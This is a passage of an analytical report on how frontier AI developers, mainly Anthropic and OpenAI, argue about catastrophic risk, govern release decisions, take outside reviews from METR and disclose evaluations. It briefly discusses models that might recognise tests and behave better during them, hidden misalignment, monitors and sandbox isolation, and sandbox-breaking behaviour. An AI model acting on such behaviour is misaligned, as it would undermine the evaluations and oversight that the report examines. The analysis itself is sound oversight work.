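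This is easier to challenge than the equivalent part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), where the headings of the first two claims were "Prior expectations" and "Alignment assessment". A reader can disagree with a statement that something is very unlikely, but not with a heading that only names a topic.

The words also show which claims the argument depends on most. Anthropic is least confident in its safeguards against undetected pervasive misalignment, so it relies heavily on Claim 3, that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. If Claim 3 were wrong, the main protection left would be the safeguards in Claim 6, which Anthropic calls only somewhat likely to work.

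Anthropic lists four limitations, and each is a possible defeater. The models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, which would undo Claim 1. Abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would weaken any inference from older models to newer ones. Models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks and behave better during them, which would make good test results weaker support for Claim 3. And context-dependent misalignment might be more harmful and harder to find than Anthropic expects, which bears on Claim 4.

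Anthropic rates the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. In the same document, Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviews the assessment. That may help catch errors, but a Claude model is a poor independent judge of whether Claude models are trustworthy.

The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also got worse, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), though no rating rose above "low". It got worse because of an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters that the company had not noticed earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the gap from May 2025 to April 2026. The change applied retroactively, so Anthropic's February verdict had been too favourable. Better capability tests would not have prevented this mistake, because a filter can perform well in tests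 and still be switched off for some of the traffic.

### How one result reaches the overall rating

Before release, Anthropic examines a model for signs of harmful aims, in what it calls an alignment assessment. In the August argument, the result supports Claim 3.4, that severe pervasive misalignment is unlikely given that assessment. Claim 3.4 is one of four supports for Claim 3:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
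- Experience with training processes deliberately designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training that Anthropic used for these models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Anthropic concludes from these four pieces of evidence that such misalignment is "very unlikely", which is a stronger claim than any one of them supports alone. That can be reasonable, because several moderate pieces of evidence can together make a strong case. The case is weaker if they could all be wrong for the same reason.

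Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Let "unlikely" mean a 15% chance and "somewhat unlikely" 30%, and suppose that each support, taken alone, would move someone from even odds to that figure. If the four are fully independent, their odds multiply:

0.18 × 0.43 × 0.43 × 0.18 ≈ 0.006, or a chance of about 0.6%

If all four repeat the same information, together they are no better than the best of them, and the chance stays at 15%. If the safeguards in Claim 6 would fail 30% of the time, the chance that a misaligned model exists and the safeguards would not stop it is about 0.2% when the four are independent and 4.5% when they repeat the same information, even though the four words of confidence are the same in both cases.

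The supports probably overlap. Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models must rest partly on earlier alignment assessments, so a flaw in the method could weaken two of the four supports. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that alignment assessments are less reliable than developers claim. If Redwood is right, Claim 3 loses more than one support. Anthropic could still defend the rating, but it would have to rely more on its safeguards and on the other two supports, both of which it calls only "somewhat unlikely".

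If an alignment assessment found alarming misalignment, the problem would no longer be unknown, so it would belong under Claim 2 instead, where Anthropic estimates the harm from problems it knows about. The overall rating could still be "low" if Anthropic judged the problem harmless or its safeguards good enough. A reader would have to check that judgement too to learn whether the assessment affected the rating.

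The steps in Anthropic's February argument about automated research are easier to check because METR graded each one. The argument began with the survey in which staff judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher.

| Step in Anthropic's argument | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
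| This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research in any field is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |
| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agrees |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident in the first step, its Risk Reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Agrees |

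METR agreed with the first and third rows but was uncertain about the second, which connects them. It accepted the conclusion mainly because of evidence outside Anthropic's argument.

Part of the problem was that the staff answered a question about AI research, while the rating covered research in every field, including biology and computer security. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy, expecting a model to automate it before other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought this was probably true but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence from the other fields. A model might fall well short of replacing an AI researcher and still speed up some other dangerous work, and the survey had no questions that could reveal this.

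### Outside reviews and Anthropic's replies

METR has reviewed several of these arguments, and Anthropic has changed some of its wording in response. METR began reviewing the February section about automated research on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic shared unpublished material. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April.

METR called Anthropic's summary of the survey result inaccurate because one participant had never given a direct answer. It proposed saying that 15 participants, after follow-up, put the chance that Opus 4.6 met the threshold below 50%, and that one did not answer directly. METR expected Anthropic to make the correction, and on 8 May it published two versions of its review, one for the existing text and one for the expected revision (METR, 2026). It had done the same in March for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 (METR,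 2026).

The correction did not change the rating. Beyond the correction, METR recommended a larger survey, neutral wording, and an answer option for a chance below 1%. It also suggested that Anthropic track its spending on AI research and the efficiency of its algorithms, which might give earlier warning than staff opinions.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's response to the argument about misalignment in the August document. The reviewers published it on 20 October and called it relatively lightweight because they had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing. After its feedback, the reviewers made minor changes and kept their conclusions. The blogger Zvi summed up METR's verdict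 as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

Reviewers can find gaps in the company's reasoning this way, but they can't easily tell whether it left out facts. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi found the August document moderately reassuring, assuming Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst.

METR could test that presumption better for automated research, because Anthropic gave it much more access. From mid-August to late October, METR studied internal data and interviewed employees. According to the blog post on the August Risk Report, Anthropic had kept its rating at "low" but was less confident in it than in February, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of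 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The two judgements are compatible because an early warning threshold is useful only if a model crosses it while the risk is low and the developer still has time to prepare. METR's doubt therefore doesn't undermine the rating, but it does suggest that Anthropic may have recorded the wrong finding. If so, Anthropic has less reason to prepare because it hasn't recognised the warning.

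METR also thought the public Risk Report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range for that estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' findings alongside Anthropic's policy and thought Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

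Outsiders can't check much of this argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could still publish those conclusions and say where redactions affected them. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reader with the same access might have reached a different view.

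Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied the same day in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy.

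The defence is plausible, since a description of what speeds up AI research could itself speed up that research. But the public still has to trust METR's reading of evidence that Anthropic chose to withhold. In the February review, the unpublished material made the risk look lower to METR than the public argument did. In the autumn, METR used its access to find more acceleration than the public document suggested. A reader therefore can't assume whether withheld evidence would make the risk look higher or lower.

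### What marginal risk does to a test result

All these arguments concern the risk from a developer's own models. A developer can also argue that a model adds little to dangers that already exist. Suppose another company already offers a model, without any filter, that helps the invented insider just as much. The insider has that help whatever the developer decides, so releasing the new model adds almost no attacks:

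marginal risk = risk with the new model available − risk without it

This is often the right comparison for a single decision about misuse, because withholding the model would deprive honest users of its benefits and barely hinder an attacker.

Under this argument, the new model's own test score matters much less. Whether it solves 30% of the network tasks or 70%, the marginal risk is close to zero as long as the rival's model does at least as well. The argument depends on the gap between the two models, so the developer needs to test the rival's model on the same tasks with equal effort. Testing the rival's model poorly would make the new model look more dangerous by comparison, while a weak test of the new model would hide a real increase in risk. The developer also has to show that attackers can use the rival's model. The comparison may not last if the rival could add a filter next month.

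The larger problem appears when many developers reason this way. Suppose each accepts a model that adds at most 0.05 attacks a year to the risk at the time. After n releases, the total added risk could be as high as:

0.05 × n

Twenty releases could together add one attack a year, as much as the first model would have added without safeguards. Every developer would still have kept to its limit, because each release raises the baseline against which the next is measured. Stelling and colleagues warn of the same danger when they say that marginal-risk clauses could lower standards across the industry.

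Anthropic's current policy partly guards against this. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company's Risk Reports should be candid about absolute risk even when a model adds little marginal risk. Anthropic did this in its February argument about automated research by considering what the danger would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. METR found the reasoning sufficient and agreed that the risk would still be very low. In this kind of assessment, a developer can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous competitor. But the result doesn't bind the developer, which can report a high absolute risk and still go ahead because the marginal risk is small.

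Marginal reasoning is also much weaker for misalignment than for misuse. An attacker who already has one capable model may gain little from another, because the two are substitutes. But a misaligned model is a separate source of danger even if another company already has one. A developer that cites a competitor's model to justify its own therefore needs to say whether it is addressing misuse or misalignment.

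## Who recommends, who decides and what each step puts on paper

At the large developers, safety staff usually write the risk argument and give advice, and senior executives decide. Boards and outside reviewers mostly get involved afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their procedures in some detail. OpenAI's leadership decides on individual deployments, while Anthropic's executives approve a periodic Risk Report that covers many models, so the reasons for any one release are harder to find at Anthropic.

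### OpenAI's two reports and one recommendation

The procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to every frontier model that the company plans to release. It also applies to agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that substantially advance the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff will use them. A major change to an existing model, such as publishing its files, can start the procedure again. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, rules on doubtful cases. The steps are:

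1. OpenAI's staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report, with any observations that should affect how SAG reads them.
2. SAG finds that the model has crossed a capability threshold, finds that it has not, or asks for a "deep dive", which means slower work such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies.
3. If the model needs safeguards, staff describe them in a Safeguards Report. It covers each plausible route to severe harm, the measures against it, how well they work, the residual risk and the limits of the evidence.
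4. SAG recommends deployment, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes stronger ones or a different kind of release.
5. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the recommendation.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

SAG's finding depends heavily on what staff write in the first report. The invented model's score on the network tasks was below the indicator level, so SAG could find that the model had not crossed the threshold and recommend no further action. The allowance for weak elicitation would affect the finding only if staff reported it or SAG asked about it.

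Suppose SAG does ask, and concludes that OpenAI should close an account after one blocked request because waiting for three would leave too much risk. Leadership could still choose three. OpenAI promises to document the reports SAG receives, along with SAG's decision and reasoning, but the promise doesn't mention leadership's reasons or the views of a SAG member who disagreed with the group.

For major deployments, OpenAI separately promises to publish its reasoning for the decision and any other decisive information about the model, though it may redact or summarise this material. The public would therefore read the company's reasons for choosing three blocked requests, but might not learn that SAG had advised one. Employees would be more likely to find out, because they can request a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information.

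SAG tries to make its demands as targeted and undisruptive as it can while still reducing the risk. That is sensible if it prevents pointless delay, but a mild recommendation may then reflect this aim as much as mild concern. SAG also takes into account the risk from other companies' models, so a reader can't infer from "recommend deployment" alone that SAG thought the model harmless.

SAG cannot block a release by itself. OpenAI has said since 2023 that the board may reverse leadership's decisions, but the board would first have to learn that SAG and leadership disagreed. SAG may also ask outside experts for an opinion on the evidence, but it doesn't have to. Any opinions they give become part of what SAG reviews.

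These rules may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing some of the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### OpenAI's reviews before release

A model can do damage long before a customer uses it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next:

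- In research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments.
- In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work.
- In external deployment, people and organisations outside OpenAI get access.

At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether its combined protections are strong enough for what the model can do and what it can reach. During research, the company is least sure how the model will behave, so it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring. It tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet or contact agents they should be cut off from. As the model gains wider access, evidence about its behaviour matters more, as does its monitorability, which is how reliably monitoring systems can spot trouble from its reasoning and actions.

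OpenAI writes that these determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. Under that wording, a model could move from training to staff use without a SAG recommendation on file. Outsiders can't tell which models SAG reviewed, though routine reviews of minor models hardly need a committee.

Training itself should also be documented. In September OpenAI called safety cases for training runs an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. In November it introduced Control Room, a system that can stop research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI requires researchers to link every job that uses a model as an agent to an approved safety case.

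Control Room gives each job an identity number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If a monitoring system stops the job, Control Room records it as terminated and refuses further requests. Cutting off the output can take up to 35 seconds because the system stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, every request is refused.

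This leaves a record of which jobs OpenAI stopped, even if nobody writes a memo. The record doesn't show whether the safety case behind a job was sound, which depends on who approved the case and how closely they read it.

### Anthropic's path from draft to approval

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Under it, the company's specialists assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Anthropic then asks other staff, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

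After approving the report, the two executives promptly send it, along with their decisions and the internal feedback, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that can elect directors. This is the closest either company's rules come to a written record of dissent, because the directors receive the objections as well as the conclusion. But Anthropic doesn't promise to answer each objection or to publish any of them. If the drafters correct the report in response to criticism, the feedback may be the only remaining sign that an earlier draft had a serious flaw.

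The timing of this paperwork makes it harder to connect to a release. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report describes the company's models as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication. A model can go on sale between two reports. Anthropic fills some of the gap by publishing a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has analysed.

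For other releases, the RSO's duties include approving relevant decisions based on the company's risk assessments. The policy doesn't prescribe a document for that approval. A reader may therefore find a system card and a Risk Report three months apart, with no record in between of what the RSO considered when approving the release.

Anthropic does promise to review some decisions after making them. If it began using a model internally between Risk Reports, and the model was risky enough for a report to cover, the next report must explain how the company made that decision and discuss whether it still appears reasonable given anything learned since. The promise is useful because the company has to judge its earlier reasoning, but it doesn't extend to public releases.

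### When Anthropic's board and trust must agree

Ordinarily, the board and the trust learn of the decision after the executives have made it. They must explicitly approve a decision to go ahead only when marginal risk plays a major role in it. This exception makes sense because executives under commercial pressure have an obvious reason to respond to a worrying test score by pointing to a rival's model.

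If Anthropic also finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, its report must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out any benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The weak point is the phrase "major role". The RSO decides how to interpret the policy, so one of the two executives whose authority the exception limits also has a large say in whether the exception applies. In the August report, Anthropic rated none of its four dangers above "low", and an executive could reasonably conclude from such ratings that the company did not need the marginal argument. It would be harder to judge whether the exception applied if the absolute risk were moderate and the comparison with competitors were one reason among several.

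OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a highly capable model without comparable ones. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI made the acknowledgement, but they can check whether Anthropic's board approved a report only if the company discloses it. However, directors who must approve a decision in advance have a power to stop it that readers of a public acknowledgement lack.

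The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to Anthropic's policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. The executives usually don't need the board's agreement to approve a report under the policy.

### Staff who can compare the two versions

Anthropic gives the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees. All staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. The public version may omit material for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, but Anthropic acknowledges each redaction and tries to justify it briefly. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to see the full text. Anthropic restricted access because the company was growing and some of the information was both important to the risk assessment and highly sensitive.

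The 200 readers serve as a check on the public version because they can object if the redactions make it misleading. But they are employees, and many presumably have a financial stake in the company, so the policy also has to protect those who complain.

Staff can report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name. They can choose from recipients that include the RSO and at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the complaint concerns the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document the complaint and its findings, protect the person from retaliation, and update the board every quarter on all complaints, substantiated or not. It must promptly tell the board about a substantiated complaint that involves a material safety risk, but telling the public is optional. Anthropic's March 2026 update also lets staff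 ask informally whether something might be a breach.

This channel is for reporting breaches of the policy, so it doesn't cover an employee who thinks the executives followed every step and still made a reckless decision. That employee can object in feedback on the draft, if Anthropic asked for any. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

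OpenAI's staff can likewise raise concerns about violations of its framework or about how the company carries it out. The latter could include a decision that followed the rules but seemed unwise. OpenAI promises to track and investigate possible breaches.

### When an outsider must review Anthropic's report

Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The public version is significantly redacted if someone who read only that version could not meaningfully assess whether they agreed with the conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted, so the board can make that finding even if the executives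 disagree.

The first condition is less well protected, and events in November 2026 exposed an ambiguity in it. One way to meet the automated-research threshold is "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase. This test describes the pace of progress, but the review rule depends on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold.

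*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that appeared a day apart. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. In a filing to investors on 10 November, Anthropic stated that the company had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

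Read literally, the policy would not require external review of a Risk Report that covered only Mythos 5.2 and weaker models, however much Anthropic redacted. This reading is better supported by the text than a wider one. Anthropic's summary of its plans for the threshold does list external review without any condition about redactions, but a footnote explains that the summary adds nothing to the commitments elsewhere in the policy. The literal reading serves the purpose of external review badly, because outside scrutiny is most useful when research begins to speed up, and Anthropic has now said that it expects this.

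The same definition also applies to Anthropic's promise to delay development and deployment. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model, it has promised to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Because the promise also covers a model that Anthropic will "imminently develop", a finding about future models could trigger the promise before it triggered the review.

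An outsider's disagreement, such as METR's over the July 2026 models, triggers neither rule, because the definition depends on what Anthropic concludes. However, since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, which may be public or private.

Anthropic requires a reviewer to have experience with dangerous-capability tests and with the ways they can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and those above them must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and these people must also have no close personal relationship with anyone there. Anthropic consults the board on the choice and needs the trust's approval. The reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, though the company may divide the sections among several of them. They judge the reasoning, the conclusions and the redactions.

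The review, however, starts only after the chief executive and RSO have approved the report. Anthropic then sends the report to the board and trust, and to reviewers within a week of that. It then asks for public comments within 30 days. A critical review could embarrass the company or change its next decision, but it would arrive too late to change the approval it examined. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider the report, and may require this later.

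A reviewer under this rule could publish anything that wasn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review. Under METR's terms in the autumn, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can use the table to see where the public argument is incomplete, though they can't check the withheld evidence.

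### The yearly check on procedure

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to assess whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer checks compliance, not whether the decisions were right. Anthropic could therefore pass even if its executives approved a badly reasoned Risk Report, as long as they held the required consultation first and sent the report to the required people.

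Procedural checks can still catch real faults. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had not designed its tests in one domain to show the safety margin its policy then required. The delay probably made little difference, but the missing margin directly affected whether a passing result meant that a model was safe. Anthropic disclosed both faults, but it does not promise in version 3.4 of its policy to publish the yearly reviewer's findings.

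### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

The other large developers' frameworks of 2025 gave less detail about the people and documents involved. Google DeepMind required an "appropriate" governance body to find the safety case adequate before general release of a model that had reached one of its critical levels. The rule did not identify that body.

At Microsoft, staff sent the capability assessments and a recommendation to the executives in charge of AI governance, who made the final decision themselves or through delegates. The recommendation had to argue that safeguards had reduced the risk to low or medium and that the model's marginal benefits outweighed the remaining risk. An outsider who read it would learn what had been accepted, but perhaps not which executive or delegate had accepted it.

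Meta's leadership could ask for more testing, require further safeguards or approve the release. Amazon's senior leaders held a go/no-go review. xAI planned to name "risk owners", each responsible for reducing particular risks. This would make it clearer who is accountable if a risk is neglected, but it doesn't establish who can stop a release.

If a company describes approval vaguely, for example by promising review by "appropriate" people, almost any signature will satisfy the promise. The vague commitments that Stelling and colleagues criticised in their study of twelve frameworks have the same effect.

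### The papers that stay inside

Most of the documents that could connect a test result to a decision have few readers:

| Document | Who sees it inside | What the developer promises the public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | SAG | Results and safeguards for major deployments, possibly redacted or summarised |
| SAG's decision and reasoning | Staff may request a summary of its recommendation | The company's reasoning for the deployment |
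| Anthropic's full Risk Report | Chief executive, RSO, board, trust and at least 200 employees | A redacted version that discloses each redaction |
| Internal criticism of the Risk Report | Chief executive, RSO, board and trust | Nothing |
| Complaints about breaches of Anthropic's policy | Those who receive them; the board through quarterly updates | Possible notice of a substantiated complaint that involves a material safety risk |
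| Anthropic's yearly compliance review | The policy names no readers | Nothing |

The second and fourth rows matter most for judging whether evidence changed a decision. SAG's reasoning could show that leadership rejected its advice. The internal criticism could show that Anthropic's executives knew of a flaw before they approved a report. Neither company promises to publish these documents, even in redacted form.

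## What system cards disclose and what they leave out

Outsiders rarely see the memos that informed a release decision, so they mostly have to judge the decision from the system card. A card can contain hundreds of test results without explaining why the developer released the model.

### What a current card contains

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted users get direct access to it. The card has a 31-page chapter on catastrophic risks and a 40-page chapter on general capabilities, which covers benchmarks in coding, science and professional work. No heading in the table of contents concerns who approved the release, when, or on whose advice.

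Anthropic publishes a system card with each model, after deciding to release it. Its own staff ran most of the tests for this model. The company also uses outside testers, under a framework written to comply with Californian and EU rules. It writes that their input contributes to its launch decisions, but that general statement doesn't show whether any of their results changed a release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the outside testers for the next version, Mythos 5.2, as the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR.

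It is harder than it should be to tell which snapshot of Mythos 5.1 produced which score. In its summary of catastrophic risk findings, Anthropic says it ran all the evaluations "in this section" on the final snapshot. Two pages later, it says several biology scores came from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without the usual safeguards, which it used to avoid refusals. People in the human trials also generally used an earlier snapshot. Anthropic had good reason to use a helpful-only snapshot and calls it representative.

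A system card covers one release and how it changes the assessment in the latest Risk Report. For Mythos 5.1, that was the August report, which described Anthropic's models as they had stood about seven weeks earlier. In the card, Anthropic refers readers to that report for why it thinks safeguards keep the biological risk low. Readers who want the whole argument therefore need both documents and have to work out which parts of the report still apply. The August report also has a section on how Anthropic reviews models before internal deployment, but the card's table of contents lists no equivalent for public release.

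### From a score to its consequence

The developer of the invented model could report its network test in either of these ways:

- The model solved 12 of 40 network tasks.
- The model solved 12 of 40 network tasks. With our 10-point elicitation allowance, we could not rule out the 50% indicator level, so we close accounts after one blocked request. If the model had solved nine or fewer, we would have released it without that rule.

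Both versions give the same score, but a reader of the shorter one can't tell whether the score affected the release.

The Mythos 5.1 card falls between the two. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers problems in laboratory work, it scored 0.58 against an expert average of 0.221. Another test measured whether the model could design DNA that gets past screening by companies that make DNA to order. It met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, below even the "low concern" level. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed its CB-1 threshold, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons.

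These scores probably made little difference to the release. Anthropic had treated earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities, and it applied the same kinds of safeguards to this one. It writes in the card that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards are already in place. A score of 0.70 on the virology tasks would probably have led to the same safeguards.

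The finding on CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, relied more on judgement. A model crosses that threshold if it can replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could not, because it had few original ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Biology experts gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Three weeks later, Anthropic cited similar weaknesses in its finding on Claude Opus 5.5.

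These are real reasons, and Anthropic published the disagreement among the chemists. But in its summary of the finding, it doesn't state what ratings, from how many experts, would have led to the opposite conclusion. It also restricted biology research in Fable 5.1 although it found the model was below the threshold, so the finding alone doesn't explain the safeguards. The LessWrong essay *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) accepts this reliance on judgement if the people involved act responsibly, but warns against it at a company looking for a reason to go ahead.

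In a simulated influence campaign, a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation, but this didn't change the card's finding. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (so easy that it can't distinguish between strong models) and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are fair. But a developer that discounts a test once a model reaches the range should also state what result it would have accepted, and Anthropic doesn't do so in the executive summary.

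### What the reports of 2025 left unexplained

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed evaluation reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He mainly objected that the companies reported strong performance by their models without explaining why the results indicated safety. For example, OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. It noted that the first was nearing saturation, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, but didn't explain why these results put o3 below that threshold.

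He found similar gaps at the other two companies. Google DeepMind gave scores on six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human performance. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. For one set of three cyber tests, it reported only that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had passed two of them.

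Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies underestimated their models. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests and 0.51 in METR's. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. He acknowledged that he had cherry-picked such examples because public information didn't allow a systematic check. The examples show that weak elicitation can hide a great deal of ability, but they can't establish how often this happens.

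A missing explanation doesn't prove that a model was dangerous, and OpenAI may have had good unpublished reasons for its finding on o3. Stein-Perlman is pessimistic about what fuller reports would achieve. In a LessWrong comment on *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he wrote that he didn't expect test results to affect companies' safeguards or release decisions much in practice.

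Researchers have since checked reporting on chemical and biological tests more systematically. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what developers should report about these tests, which they developed with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) then applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three scored the report independently, and then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

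At least one of the three reports met 16 of 23 criteria in whole or in part, and eight in full. Reporting on individual tests was weaker:

| Report | Criteria met at least in part |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another |
| Claude 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test |

No report met the other seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, describing the elicitation in full, and stating concretely what evidence would have overturned the conclusion. The last matters most for a release decision, because without it a reader can't tell whether a worse score would have changed anything. Stein-Perlman had asked for the same thing.

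Smaller omissions can also mislead. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice version of VCT, which suggested no progress. In the harder format that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The makers published that recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it.

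Reed and colleagues, who had all helped write the STREAM standard, studied only three reports. All three predate STREAM, so a low count doesn't mean that a company broke a promise. But the researchers had chosen some of the most detailed reports available. Other companies had published too little to compare, or no report at all for their flagship models.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined how fully reports describe the circumstances of a test, including who ran it, what access the testers had and who paid them. They scored 20 reports by developers and outside testers, published between 2023 and 2025, on nine items from 0 (absent) to 2 (comprehensive). The average score was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on the scope of the test (1.25) but poorly on testers' access and resources (0.35).

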